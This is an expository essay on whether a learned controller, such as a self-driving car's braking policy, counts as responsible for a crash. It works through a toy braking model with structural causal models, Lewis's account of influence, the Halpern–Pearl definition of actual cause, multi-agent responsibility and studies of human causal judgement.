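# Counterfactual influence and the responsibility of learned controllers for outcomes

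## Learned controllers, outcomes and responsibility

A learned controller is a policy, meaning a rule that turns observations into actions, whose parameters come from training rather than from a programmer. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the controller responds to each input. In a neural network, they are mainly the weights. Learned controllers drive cars, fly drones and move legged robots. When one is involved in a crash or some other harm, an investigator can ask whether different parameters would have changed the outcome, a question that is hard to ask about a human driver. The answer is often yes, and an engineer can sometimes check it by rerunning the scene in a simulator with other parameters.

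People disagree about whether counterfactual influence over an outcome makes a learned controller responsible for it. Some hold that this influence is enough, some that the controller must also have caused the outcome, and others that it can be responsible without having caused it. They also disagree about whether a machine can be responsible for anything, or whether only the people who build, sell and use it can. These positions draw on the philosophy of causation, moral philosophy, law and computer science, which use the word "responsible" in several senses.

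### How training sets the parameters

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small neural network, with 1,358,211 parameters, to drive in a simulator. Twenty times a second the network takes in the last five frames from a forward camera and a laser scanner, along with speed readings and points marking the lane ahead, and it returns three numbers: throttle, brake and steering. Kieto used behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert. The expert here was the simulator's own autopilot, and the recordings came to 236,882 five-frame windows, or about 3.3 hours of driving. Training adjusts the parameters, written θ, so as to shrink the average gap between the network's actions and the expert's:

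θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(π_θ(o), a)

Here o is an observation, a is the expert's action, π_θ(o) is the action that the network with parameters θ gives for o, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the difference between the two actions. The formula contains no term for collisions, so any caution in the network's actions comes from copying the expert.

A single training run produces many controllers. Kieto's run lasted 53 passes over the data, and the released version is a copy of the parameters from the tenth. Shortly after that, training became unstable, and for a time the network's steering predictions matched none of the expert's turns. A copy saved then would have had the same design and training data but would presumably have driven badly. The released file also includes some numbers that training did not set. The code that marks the order of the five frames kept its random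 starting values because the software had stored it as a constant.

Controllers can be trained by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, usually in simulation, and training favours parameters that score better on a stated objective. According to *DriveZero* (2026), one advantage is that the controller can learn from the consequences of its own actions, whereas a recorded drive contains only the one future that happened.

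Engineers also combine learned and hand-written parts. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model already in production. They froze its vision component and retrained the policy layers that produce the driving output. To keep a safe speed and distance, their system relies on the original model's estimate of the vehicle ahead and a rule-based layer that governs speed. If a car using this system braked late, changing the parameters of the retrained layers might make no difference, since the fault could lie in the frozen component or the rule-based layer.

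### Acting in a closed loop

A controller on the road works in a closed loop: each action changes the scene, and the changed scene supplies the next observation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a loop as

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where x is the current state, F(x) is the change that would happen anyway, u(x) is the network's output, B translates that output into an effect on the state, ε is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and δ is the length of the time step. For a car heading towards a barrier, x holds two numbers, distance and speed. F shortens the distance at a rate equal to the speed, and u lowers the speed when the brakes come on.

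A one-minute drive at twenty steps a second takes 1,200 decisions, and errors can compound. A slightly wrong steering angle puts the car somewhere the expert never drove, where the network has no examples to copy and its next error may be larger. Kieto cites the standard bound on how much worse the network can do than the expert, which grows with the square of the number of steps. This bound is a worst case, and Kieto's network drove for hours without a collision, though it was alone on the road.

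The loop matters for responsibility because a crash can result from a long series of outputs rather than a single one. Each output affects the observation used to produce the next, and the same parameters produce them all.

### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car has a single learned parameter θ, the distance from a barrier at which it brakes, and its brakes slow it at 7.5 m/s². Training uses three demonstrations, all at 12 m/s, in which human drivers braked 11, 12 and 13 m from the barrier. It picks the θ that minimizes the sum of squared differences from those distances, which is their average, 12 m. This is a good value at 12 m/s, because the car needs 12² / (2 × 7.5) = 9.6 m to stop.

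Then the car approaches a barrier at 15 m/s. It needs 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 m to stop but brakes with 12 m left, so it hits the barrier at √(15² − 2 × 7.5 × 12) = √45, about 6.7 m/s. Any θ of at least 15 m would have avoided the collision.

Real emergency-braking systems are more complex. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), a neural network sets the braking force from camera images, but the requirement is still that the distance to the vehicle ahead must not reach zero before the speed does.

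A structural causal model puts the example in a form that permits exact "what if" questions. It consists of a set of variables and an equation for each variable whose value the model determines. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, split the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values follow from the equations. For the car, let M be the average distance in the demonstrations and S the approach speed; both are exogenous. The equations are:

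- θ = M (training copies the average)
- D = θ (on this approach the brakes come on at distance D)
- V = √(S² − 15D), or 0 if 15D is greater than S² (speed at the barrier)
- C = 1 if V is above 0, otherwise C = 0 (collision or none)

With M = 12 and S = 15, the equations give θ = 12, D = 12, V ≈ 6.7 and C = 1. They assume certain background conditions, such as a dry road, much as the gas grill example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) assumes enough oxygen for a flame.

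An intervention sets a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and solving the other equations again. Setting θ to 15 replaces the equation θ = M, so D becomes 15, V becomes 0 and the car stops. M stays at 12 because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of the variable, so it doesn't imply that the drivers in the demonstrations braked earlier.

### Changing a parameter and changing an action

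Setting D to 15 while leaving θ at 12, as if a passenger had pressed the brake three metres sooner, also prevents the collision in the model. This changes one action but not how the controller generally responds. Changing D and changing θ have different effects once the model includes a second approach the next day, with its own braking distance D₂ = θ. If only D is set to 15, the car still brakes at 12 m the next day and crashes again if it is travelling at 15 m/s. Setting θ to 15 instead makes it brake at 15 m on both days.

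In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) represent this difference by using one variable for a decision and another for the rule that produces it from what the agent observes. Fixing the decision cuts its link to the rule, while changing the rule affects everything that depends on the rule. They also point out that when two agents run the same code, "changing the rule" can mean changing the copy in one machine or the code in every machine that uses it. The same ambiguity arises when a manufacturer ships θ = 12 to ten thousand cars. Changing the copy in the car that crashed is enough for a question about that one crash.

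Software for examining failures makes a similar separation. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) models a run of a language-model agent as a structural causal model. One operation forces a single action, another swaps the whole model from a chosen step onwards, and a third draws the action again from the unchanged model. Because such agents act partly at random, the new draw can lead to a different outcome with no change to any parameter, so the comparison must be between probabilities of failure rather than between two single runs. The braking car is a convenient example partly because it has no randomness.

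*Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes interventions made before an agent's policy is fixed, to which the policy may adapt, from later interventions, to which it cannot. If the approach speed had been 15 m/s during the demonstrations, the drivers would probably have braked earlier and training would have produced a larger θ. But the speed rose only after training, so θ stayed at 12.

### The parameter test

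In the parameter test, we check whether the outcome would have been different had the controller's parameters been different. The car's collision meets this test, since C = 1 at θ = 12 and C = 0 at θ = 15. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, meaning that the outcome would not have occurred if the candidate condition had been absent or different.

Whether a change to θ changes the outcome depends on how one describes the outcome. With a θ of 14 m, the car still hits the barrier, but at about 3.9 m/s instead of 6.7 m/s. This changes the outcome if it is described as "a collision at 6.7 m/s", but not if it is described as "a collision". A θ of 10 m raises the impact speed to about 8.7 m/s. A range of changes to θ thus produces a range of changes in how hard the car hits and whether it hits at all, which is the kind of pattern the philosopher David Lewis called influence.

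The test can also give no. Suppose the barrier had fallen off a lorry 10 m in front of the car. The car could then have begun braking at 10 m at the earliest, and would have hit the barrier at about 8.7 m/s or faster whatever the value of θ. The test therefore gives no for the outcome "a collision".

The meaning of "different parameters" is clear for a controller with one parameter, but less so for Kieto's network, which has 1,358,211. For almost any given crash, there may well be some setting of those parameters that avoids it, perhaps by never moving the car. The result can therefore depend on which alternative settings are considered.

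The test also differs from the questions investigators more commonly ask about software. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that answers counterfactual questions about a simulated car after a crash at a junction. The car had pulled out without right of way, in front of another car that was signalling a turn but went straight on. An investigator can ask whether the car might have stayed put if the signal had been different. Such questions vary the scene and keep the program fixed, while the parameter test does the reverse. An investigator could learn that the braking car's rule ignores speed by varying the scene and finding that the car stops safely at 12 m/s but not at 15 m/s.

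### What "responsible" can mean

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of responsibility, then divides the moral sense into two. All of these senses apply to the crash, though not all to the same parties.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is a cause of it, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. For example, a barrier in the lane, a speed of 15 m/s, brakes of the stated strength and no braking before 12 m together guarantee a collision. The other conditions would not guarantee it without the late braking, so the late braking counts as a cause, and so does the speed by the same test. Other definitions of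 an actual cause, meaning an event that caused one particular outcome, give different results in harder cases.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, measure the causal responsibility of the human user instead. For repeated tasks, their score is the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the system's information and choices are known. The score is 1 if the system contributed nothing to the action and 0 if it fully determined it. Where a car started an emergency stop without the driver's involvement, they put the driver's responsibility at zero. The calculation does not include the engineers who chose the demonstrations.

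Role responsibility concerns the tasks and duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The car has the task of stopping short of barriers. Its engineers have duties, which plausibly include testing the car at the speeds people will drive it. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties, and that a task should be achievable. The car's task is not achievable in the case where the barrier falls 10 m ahead, because the car would fail whatever braking distance it chose.

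Someone who is legally liable for an outcome can be punished or made to pay compensation. To establish negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. An injured passenger might make that case against the manufacturer for releasing a car that nobody had tested above 12 m/s. Porter and colleagues observe that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, so the passenger could not sue the car itself.

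Moral responsibility, in the sense of being the author of an outcome, has three conditions on their account: the actor was a cause of the outcome, could have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen it. An engineer who knew that people would drive the car at 15 m/s may meet all three. The car does not, on their view, because AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise. The parameter test is a weak reply to this as it stands. With other parameters the car would have braked in time, but the condition concerns what the actor could have chosen, and the car could not choose its θ.

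Accountability means being properly subject to demands for explanation, correction or sanction for an outcome. Porter and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean deserving resentment, blame or a demand for an apology. On their account, only someone who is morally responsible and has fallen short of a duty or a standard of care can deserve these. The broader sense includes demands that involve no blame. After the crash, a regulator might require the manufacturer to explain the 12 m, raise it in every car and pay a fine. The correction would change the car, but the regulator would demand it from the company. Judson and colleagues similarly direct sanctions at the people who control the program. They examine the program to judge those people, and they treat present-day systems as stand-ins for someone who can answer for the outcome.

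Being responsible in one of these senses doesn't imply being responsible in the others. The late braking can be a cause of the crash even though the car has no legal liability, and a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product under strict product liability even if no one deserves moral blame. A claim that the controller "was responsible" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says in which sense.

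### The question in dispute

Other factors besides the braking distance also pass this kind of test. At 13 m/s the car would have stopped, so the collision depended on its speed. It also depended on the choice of training data, because a fourth demonstration, by a cautious driver who braked at 24 m, would have raised the average to 15 m and prevented the collision. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) presents a method for studying this last kind of dependence, which estimates how a finished model's behaviour would have differed without the updates from one stage of training. The drivers, the engineers and the speed all made a difference, but few people would hold them responsible in the same way or to the same extent. People who hold the rival views can accept all these calculations and still disagree about what the 15 m result implies about responsibility.

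## The view that counterfactual influence is enough

The simplest reading of the 15 m result is that the controller was responsible for the collision because a different θ would have prevented it. On this view, an investigator needs to show only that the outcome varied with the parameters, not that the controller drove the car into the barrier or understood what a barrier was.

This view has practical appeal. After a crash, people want to know what to change, and anything that influenced the outcome is a candidate. Learned parameters are especially convenient candidates because an engineer can change them.

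The view is most plausible as a claim about causal responsibility. It is too broad as a claim about blame, because the approach speed also influenced the collision and nobody blames the speed. A defender can narrow the claim to say that a party is responsible for an outcome if it had influence over the outcome and had the task of preventing it. This covers the controller, which had the task of stopping short of barriers, but not the speed.

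### From dependence to influence

David Lewis supplied the theory behind this view, although he was explaining causation rather than responsibility. His 1973 analysis, which Björnsson sets out in *How effects depend on their causes*, counts an event c as a cause of an event e if e counterfactually depends on c, or if a chain of such dependences runs from c to e. Including chains helps with some cases of preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused.

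Chains of dependence also count some things as causes that are not. In one of Björnsson's examples, Cory takes vitamin pills on a voyage across the Atlantic, loses them in a storm and gets scurvy. Her scurvy depended on her having no pills, which depended on her losing them, which depended on her bringing them aboard. Yet bringing the pills did not cause the scurvy. Someone applying Lewis's idea to a controller can avoid this problem by dropping the chain and requiring the outcome itself to depend on the parameters, as in the parameter test.

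Dependence also suits events that either happen or do not, whereas θ is a number. To judge what would have happened without c, Lewis considered the possible worlds most like ours in which c is absent. The worlds most like ours in which θ is not 12 m are presumably those in which it is 11.9 or 12.1 m, and in those the car still hits the barrier, at about 6.8 or 6.6 m/s. On this account, "if θ had not been 12, there would have been no collision" is false, even though a θ of 15 would have prevented it.

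In 2000 Lewis turned from dependence to influence. He held that C influences E if a substantial range of altered versions of C, none too distant from what happened, would have led to versions of E that differ in whether, when or how E occurs. C is then a cause of E if a chain of influence connects them. The table applies the definition to the car approaching at 15 m/s, with time measured from when the car is 15 m from the barrier.

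| Braking distance θ (m) | Speed at the barrier (m/s) | Time of impact (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 1.18 |
| 11 | 7.7 | 1.23 |
| 12 | 6.7 | 1.31 |
| 13 | 5.5 | 1.40 |
| 14 | 3.9 | 1.55 |
| 15 | 0 | no impact |

Both the speed and the time of the impact change with every metre, though not evenly. Going from 10 to 11 m reduces the impact speed by 0.9 m/s, while going from 14 to 15 m removes the last 3.9 m/s. Each extra metre of braking removes the same amount of energy, and energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so the speed drops fastest near the end.

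The car avoids the collision only at 15 m. If 15 m is too distant from 12 m to count, the controller influenced when and how hard the car hit, but not whether it hit. Lewis does not specify how distant is too distant, and for a network with a million parameters, that is a separate matter of dispute.

### Is influence too cheap?

Jonathan Schaffer, Michael Strevens and other philosophers objected that some things that qualify as causes under Lewis's theory are not causes. Björnsson gives the example of rain that delays a forest fire and changes its direction. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but it would be absurd to say that the rain caused the fire.

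In the braking car example, a headwind could play the role of the rain. Suppose it had slowed the car from 15.5 to 15 m/s before the car reached the barrier. Without the wind, the car would have hit at about 7.8 m/s instead of 6.7, so the wind influenced the collision but, if anything, made it less severe.

The objection is more serious when it concerns the controller itself. When the barrier falls off a lorry 10 m ahead, the car hits it at 8.7 m/s with θ at 12 m. It would have hit the barrier at 9.5 m/s with θ at 9 m, and at 10.2 m/s with θ at 8 m. So θ influences the collision and is a cause of it on Lewis's definition, although no value of θ would have prevented it. If influence is enough for responsibility, this controller is responsible for the collision even though no other braking distance would have reduced the impact speed.

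A defender could answer that the controller is responsible only for the difference it made. It made no difference to whether the car crashed, and compared with a θ of 8 m it made the crash milder. This seems right, but a defender who accepts it can no longer claim that any kind of influence makes a controller responsible for the collision itself.

Another answer is that influence comes in degrees, and only the things with the most influence count as causes. In Björnsson's version, c is a cause of e if e depends on c, or if c influences e more than the alternatives that would have taken its place. This works when two people throw pebbles at a window and one pebble arrives first, because small changes to that pebble alter how the glass shatters and small changes to the other have almost no effect.

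The view fails in a case that Björnsson bases on a story by Schaffer. In a magical world, the spell cast from the highest place each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell to turn a prince into a frog. Cerridwen, on a higher mountain, was ready to cast the same spell if he failed. Small changes to Merlin's spell make no difference to the outcome, because Cerridwen would have stepped in, but small changes to her intention could make a large difference. Judged by degree of influence, the cause would be Cerridwen's intention, yet it was Merlin's spell that turned the prince into a frog.

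Degrees of influence also need a scale. Half a metre per second of headwind changed the impact speed by 1.1 m/s, and raising θ from 12 to 13 m changes it by 1.2 m/s. Whether the wind had about as much influence as the controller depends on whether the headwind and the increase in θ are equally large changes, and the definition gives no way to compare them.

Counting changes avoids the problem of units. In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg use Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate cause. In their example, Bobby McDonald tied with his opponent in a Kentucky council election, at 669 votes each. His wife Katie had not voted, because he told her that one vote would not matter.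 Her vote would have won him the election, so N is 0 and her score is 1. If the opponent had won by two votes, one would have had to remove one of the opponent's votes before the outcome depended on Katie's, so N would have been 1 and her score ½.

For the collision, θ scores 1, since changing it alone would have prevented the crash. The headwind scores 0, because no value of θ would have made the car crash with the wind and stop without it. But the approach speed also scores 1, so the count excludes factors like the rain but doesn't separate the controller from its circumstances. A high score does not imply blame either. Bobby did not blame Katie, and Lagnado and Gerstenberg say that responsibility also depends, separately, on how much anyone expected her vote to matter.

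### The but-for test

Courts have long tested for counterfactual dependence by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), an English court found a hospital negligent because its casualty doctor had declined to see a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The claim still failed because the man would probably have died even with proper treatment.

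Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, pairs this test with a second one, in which a court considers how a reasonable person would have acted in the defendant's position. In a negligence case, the second test helps determine which alternative the first test uses. The court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care, rather than if they had done whatever would have avoided the harm.

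The parameter test is a but-for test with θ in place of the defendant's conduct, and its result depends just as much on the choice of alternative. An engineer picks 15 m because braking at that distance avoids the collision. But if a carefully developed car of this kind would have braked at 14 m, the collision would still have happened, at 3.9 m/s instead of 6.7 m/s, and the shortfall in care would explain only the difference in speed. If a carefully developed car would have braked at 16 m, the whole collision depended on the shortfall.

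The law therefore only partly supports the view. Dependence is one of several elements of a negligence claim, and courts relax the but-for test in some cases where two causes were each sufficient for the harm.

### Could the agent have prevented it?

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several people or machines act together or against one another, use a different version of the idea. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, begin with the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher whose 1969 wording they use, stated the principle in order to argue against it. They take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If a harm has occurred, agent i is responsible for it when

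there is an action a of agent i such that, for every combination b of the others' actions, (a, b) leads to no harm.

The principle gives only a necessary condition for responsibility, that the agent could have prevented the harm. Jiang and Naumov turn it into a definition, which makes that condition sufficient as well.

Jiang and Naumov illustrate this view with two factories that can dump a pollutant into a river, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If factory A has 20 kg and factory B has 10 kg, and both dump, only A is responsible, because A could have saved the fish by holding back and B could not. If each has 10 kg, both are responsible. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same time, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the fish if the other had dumped. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap.

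Suppose that A dumps its 20 kg and B dumps nothing. The fish die, but they would have lived if A had not dumped, so their death depended on A. Yet A could not have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped too, so A is not responsible under the strategic definition. This is hard to accept, since A was the only polluter.

Making the factories act in turn removes the gap in some cases. If A holds back and B, deciding second, sees this and dumps anyway, B is responsible, but if A dumps first, nobody is. For those cases Jiang and Naumov introduce second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the gap. A has it because, had A held back, B would have been responsible for any dead fish. They prove that when n agents each act once, in a fixed sequence, at least one is responsible at some order no higher than n.

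The result also depends on when the analysis starts. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. Once the uncle had braked, the lorry driver could not have prevented the collision, so by their definition only the uncle was responsible. If the analysis had started a minute earlier, when the lorry driver could have kept a longer distance, he would presumably have been responsible as well.

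If the analysis of the braking car starts 15 m from the barrier, braking there would have prevented the collision, so the controller had a winning strategy and is responsible. But "had a strategy" here means only that the brakes could have carried out the action. Porter and colleagues require more for moral responsibility, namely the ability to choose otherwise.

If agents are responsible only for outcomes they could have guaranteed avoiding, there can be cases where no one is responsible. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two autonomous cars approaching a snowy junction, where they will collide if neither stops. The first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 if it brakes, and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. Neither car could have guaranteed avoiding the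 crash, because its brakes might have failed to stop it, so neither is responsible under this strict definition.

Mu and Najib score each car by its contribution to the probability of the crash. They hold some cars to what they actually did and let the others do whatever makes a crash least likely:

- with neither car held, both brake, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- with only the first held to not braking, it is 0.6
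- with only the second held to not braking, it is 0.2
- with both held, it is 1

A car's score is its average contribution over the two orders of adding the cars, which economists call its Shapley value. The first car scores ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second scores ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first scores higher because it had the better chance of stopping.

The same calculation removes the gap in the river example. If both factories dump 20 kg, each scores ½, and if only A dumps, A scores 1 and B scores 0. So the gap comes from requiring a guarantee, not from counterfactual reasoning itself. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility, and calculating their scores requires knowing the probabilities.

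### Failures to act

The braking car's fault was an omission, because it travelled three metres without braking when it should have been braking. Many controller failures are omissions, in which the controller does not brake, turn, or hand over to the driver in time. Omissions are difficult for theories that require a cause to pass energy or force to its effect. The brakes had removed four-fifths of the car's kinetic energy by the time it reached the barrier, and the car already had the remaining fifth before the controller acted, so in terms of energy the controller only made the crash milder.

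Counterfactual influence does not have this difficulty, because "if the car had braked at 15 m" makes sense whether or not anything passes from the controller to the barrier. This is probably the best argument for the view.

Even some people who think that omissions cause nothing accept part of this view. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), holds that an absence is not a cause, but that people can still be responsible for what they fail to do. If a parent watches a child drown in a shallow pool, then on Moore's account the parent did not cause the death. But the death depended on the parent's failure to act, and this dependence is a second ground of responsibility, weaker than causing.

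Schaffer replied, in *Disconnection and Responsibility* (2012), that disconnection is causal. He uses the word to mean removing something that was holding an effect back. Pulling a gun's trigger typically releases a catch that was restraining a spring, and the spring supplies the force. If disconnection were not causal, someone who shot another person dead would not have caused the death.

Vehicle brakes are another example. On many heavy lorries, springs apply the parking brake and air pressure holds it off, so a controller applies this brake by letting air out. In an ordinary car, pressing the pedal applies the brakes by adding hydraulic pressure. It would be strange if a controller could cause the car to stop but not the lorry.

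Either position supports the view that influence is enough. If Moore is right, influence can ground some responsibility without causation, and if Schaffer is right, the late braking did cause the crash. But the collision depended on far too many omissions. A passenger could have pulled the handbrake, and a passer-by could have dragged the barrier away. Excluding the passer-by requires saying that he had no duty to move barriers, which is a fact about duties, not influence. Therefore, if Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system cannot have duties, Moore's second ground applies more easily to the engineers than to the car.

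### How people judge causes

Experiments on ordinary causal judgement also support the view, up to a point. In a preliminary study reported in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) showed people short clips in which one billiard ball, A, hit another, B, which then went through a gate or missed it. One group of 41 people judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. Another 41 judged whether B would have gone through without A. Across 18 clips, the two groups' average answers correlated at r = .96, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

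That study left open whether people were responding to the visible collisions rather than to what would have happened otherwise. Experiment 1 addressed this with pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically. In some pairs, one clip had a brick that would have stopped B if A had not been there, and in the other clip the brick was out of the way. In other pairs, a teleport was on in one clip and off in the other. The 82 participants gave very different causal ratings to the two clips in a pair, which a theory based only on the actual collision cannot explain.

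Their causal and counterfactual judgements correlated at .95 overall, at .99 for people who answered the counterfactual questions first and at .92 for those who answered the causal ones first. Practice and feedback from the counterfactual questions may therefore explain some of the match, but most of it remains without them.

In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues looked for signs that people imagine the alternative without prompting. According to Gerstenberg's summary, when people answered causal or counterfactual questions, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements ended near the path that B would have taken without A, compared with 8% for people who only had to judge where the ball ended up.

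With more than one possible cause, a single contrast no longer captures people's judgements. Gerstenberg and colleagues combine several in their model:

responsibility = α + P_DM × (β₁P_W + β₂P_H + β₃P_S + β₄P_R)

P_DM is the probability that removing the candidate would have changed the outcome in any detail, including its exact time and place. P_W is the probability that removing it would have changed whether the outcome occurred. P_H is 1 if nudging the candidate slightly would have changed the details and 0 otherwise. P_S is the probability that the candidate would have made the difference if the other candidates had been removed, and P_R is the probability that it would have done so if the others had been moved slightly. The β weights are the importance of each contrast and can vary between people, and α adjusts for the rating scale.

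Experiment 2 used 32 clips with three balls. In one, ball E rolled through the gate untouched, but only because ball B had knocked ball A out of its path. People judged that E would have missed without B, but they gave B a fairly low rating for E's success. In another, one ball hit a second, which knocked E into the gate. People gave the second ball a fairly high rating even though they thought E would have gone in without it. So people care about how a candidate cause affected an outcome as well as whether it did. The low rating for B also fits Moore's idea that dependence without a physical connection is a weaker ground for responsibility.

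Other evidence points the opposite way. In experiments by Chang (2009), which Gerstenberg and colleagues review, a toy train knocked down a house of cards after someone pushed the train or opened a gate in front of it. Participants gave higher ratings when the house would otherwise have stood, and their ratings did not depend on whether the person had pushed the train or opened the gate.

When the candidates for responsibility are agents, their intentions matter too. Gerstenberg describes animations in which a blue figure tries to help or hinder a red figure that is heading for a star. In one of them, red would have failed even without blue, because a block was already in the way. People still held blue responsible, because blue had wanted red to fail. Their judgements of responsibility therefore depend on more than influence, and it is unclear what they would consider instead of intention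 when judging a braking rule with one parameter.

All these results concern what people call a cause, or whom they hold responsible, and people may be mistaken. The results are also hard to apply to the car. For the billiard balls, the main comparison is with what would have happened if a ball had been removed. If we remove the controller from the car without replacing it, the car never brakes and hits the barrier at 15 m/s, so by that comparison the controller did not cause the collision and reduced its force. The controller appears at fault only if we compare it with another that brakes sooner. Gerstenberg notes that people can also make this kind of comparison, by imagining someone else in an agent's place, but he leaves open when they prefer it.

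## The view that the controller must have caused the outcome

Other writers hold that a controller is responsible for an outcome only if it caused that outcome, and that asking what would have happened otherwise is an unreliable way to tell whether it did. Their main evidence is cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome, so the outcome does not depend on whatever actually caused it.

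### A false alarm

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a clear road ahead and a lorry 8 m behind. A faulty sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, and the learned controller brakes at 7.5 m/s². The lorry driver takes 1.5 s to react, but the lorry hits the car after 1.46 s, closing at about 11 m/s.

The car also has a monitor, a hand-written program that brakes if the controller has not. It reads the same faulty sensor, and if the controller had not braked, the monitor would have done so 0.2 s later. The lorry would then have hit the car just as hard, 0.2 s later and 4 m further down the road.

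With other parameters the controller might have kept driving, but the monitor would then have braked and the lorry would still have hit the car. The answer to the parameter test is therefore "no" for the outcome "a collision". But the controller did brake and the monitor did not, so this is a case of preemption, in which the controller's braking caused a collision that the monitor would otherwise have caused.

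Someone who thinks that influence is enough can reply that the controller is a cause on Lewis's definition because it influenced when and where the collision happened. But it is a cause only in the way that rain is a cause of the forest fire it delays. They can also point out that the collision depended on the sensor, since neither program would have braked if the sensor had worked. This is true, and it helps an engineer see that retraining the controller alone would not have prevented the crash. But it doesn't show whether the controller or the monitor brought the crash about.

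Five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, are enough to model the case:

- L: the learned controller commands braking
- A: the monitor's alarm is on
- LB = L (the car brakes on the controller's command)
- MB = A and not LB (the car brakes on the monitor's command)
- C = LB or MB (collision)

In the actual crash, L = 1 and A = 1, so LB = 1, MB = 0 and C = 1. Setting L to 0 makes LB 0, which makes MB 1, so C is still 1.

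Lewis's chains of dependence do not help here. *Causation As Influence* distinguishes early preemption, in which the effect depends on an intermediate event that depends on the preempting cause, from late preemption, in which there is no such chain. If the controller's command had shut the monitor down before the brakes came on, the collision would have depended on the braking, which would have depended on the command. In the false alarm, the monitor stays ready until the car is braking, so the collision does not depend even on LB.

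Andreas and Günther make a similar point in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, using the example of two people who each throw a rock that breaks a window. The breaking depends on neither throw, but surely it had a cause.

### Dependence and production

In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall argued that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, describe dependence as whether the effect would change if the cause had been different, and production as whether influence passes from cause to effect through a series of intermediates. The controller produced the collision, because its command led to the braking that led to the impact, but the collision did not depend on the command.

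An outcome can also depend on an action that did not produce it. Suppose a technician had switched off a device that would have warned the lorry driver in time. The collision depends on what the technician did, but no series of events runs from the technician to the impact, because the technician only removed something that would have prevented it. If responsibility followed dependence alone, only the technician would be responsible, and if it followed production alone, only the controller would be. Neither result is attractive, which is a reason to want a definition that allows for both dependence and production.

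Hall allowed only events, not absences, as links in production, and he saw that the result then depends on how detailed the description is. For example, the controller of a heavy lorry's parking brake produces the braking if the description includes only the command and the springs, but not if it also includes the loss of air pressure, which is an absence. Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, avoid this by allowing absences as links too. Hall later gave up the idea that there are two concepts of causation.

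### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Let X stand for one or more variables. On the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
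2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets conditions 1 and 2.

To test the controller's command, let W contain only MB, whose actual value is 0. If L is 0 and MB stays at 0, then LB = 0 and C = 0, so L = 1 meets the second condition. L = 1 also has no smaller part, because it involves only one variable, so the command caused the collision.

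The monitor's alarm did not cause the collision. If A is set to 0, LB is still 1 and the lorry still hits the car, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that. Changing A and L together would prevent the collision if MB were determined by its equation, but L qualifies as a cause on its own, so the third condition excludes the pair.

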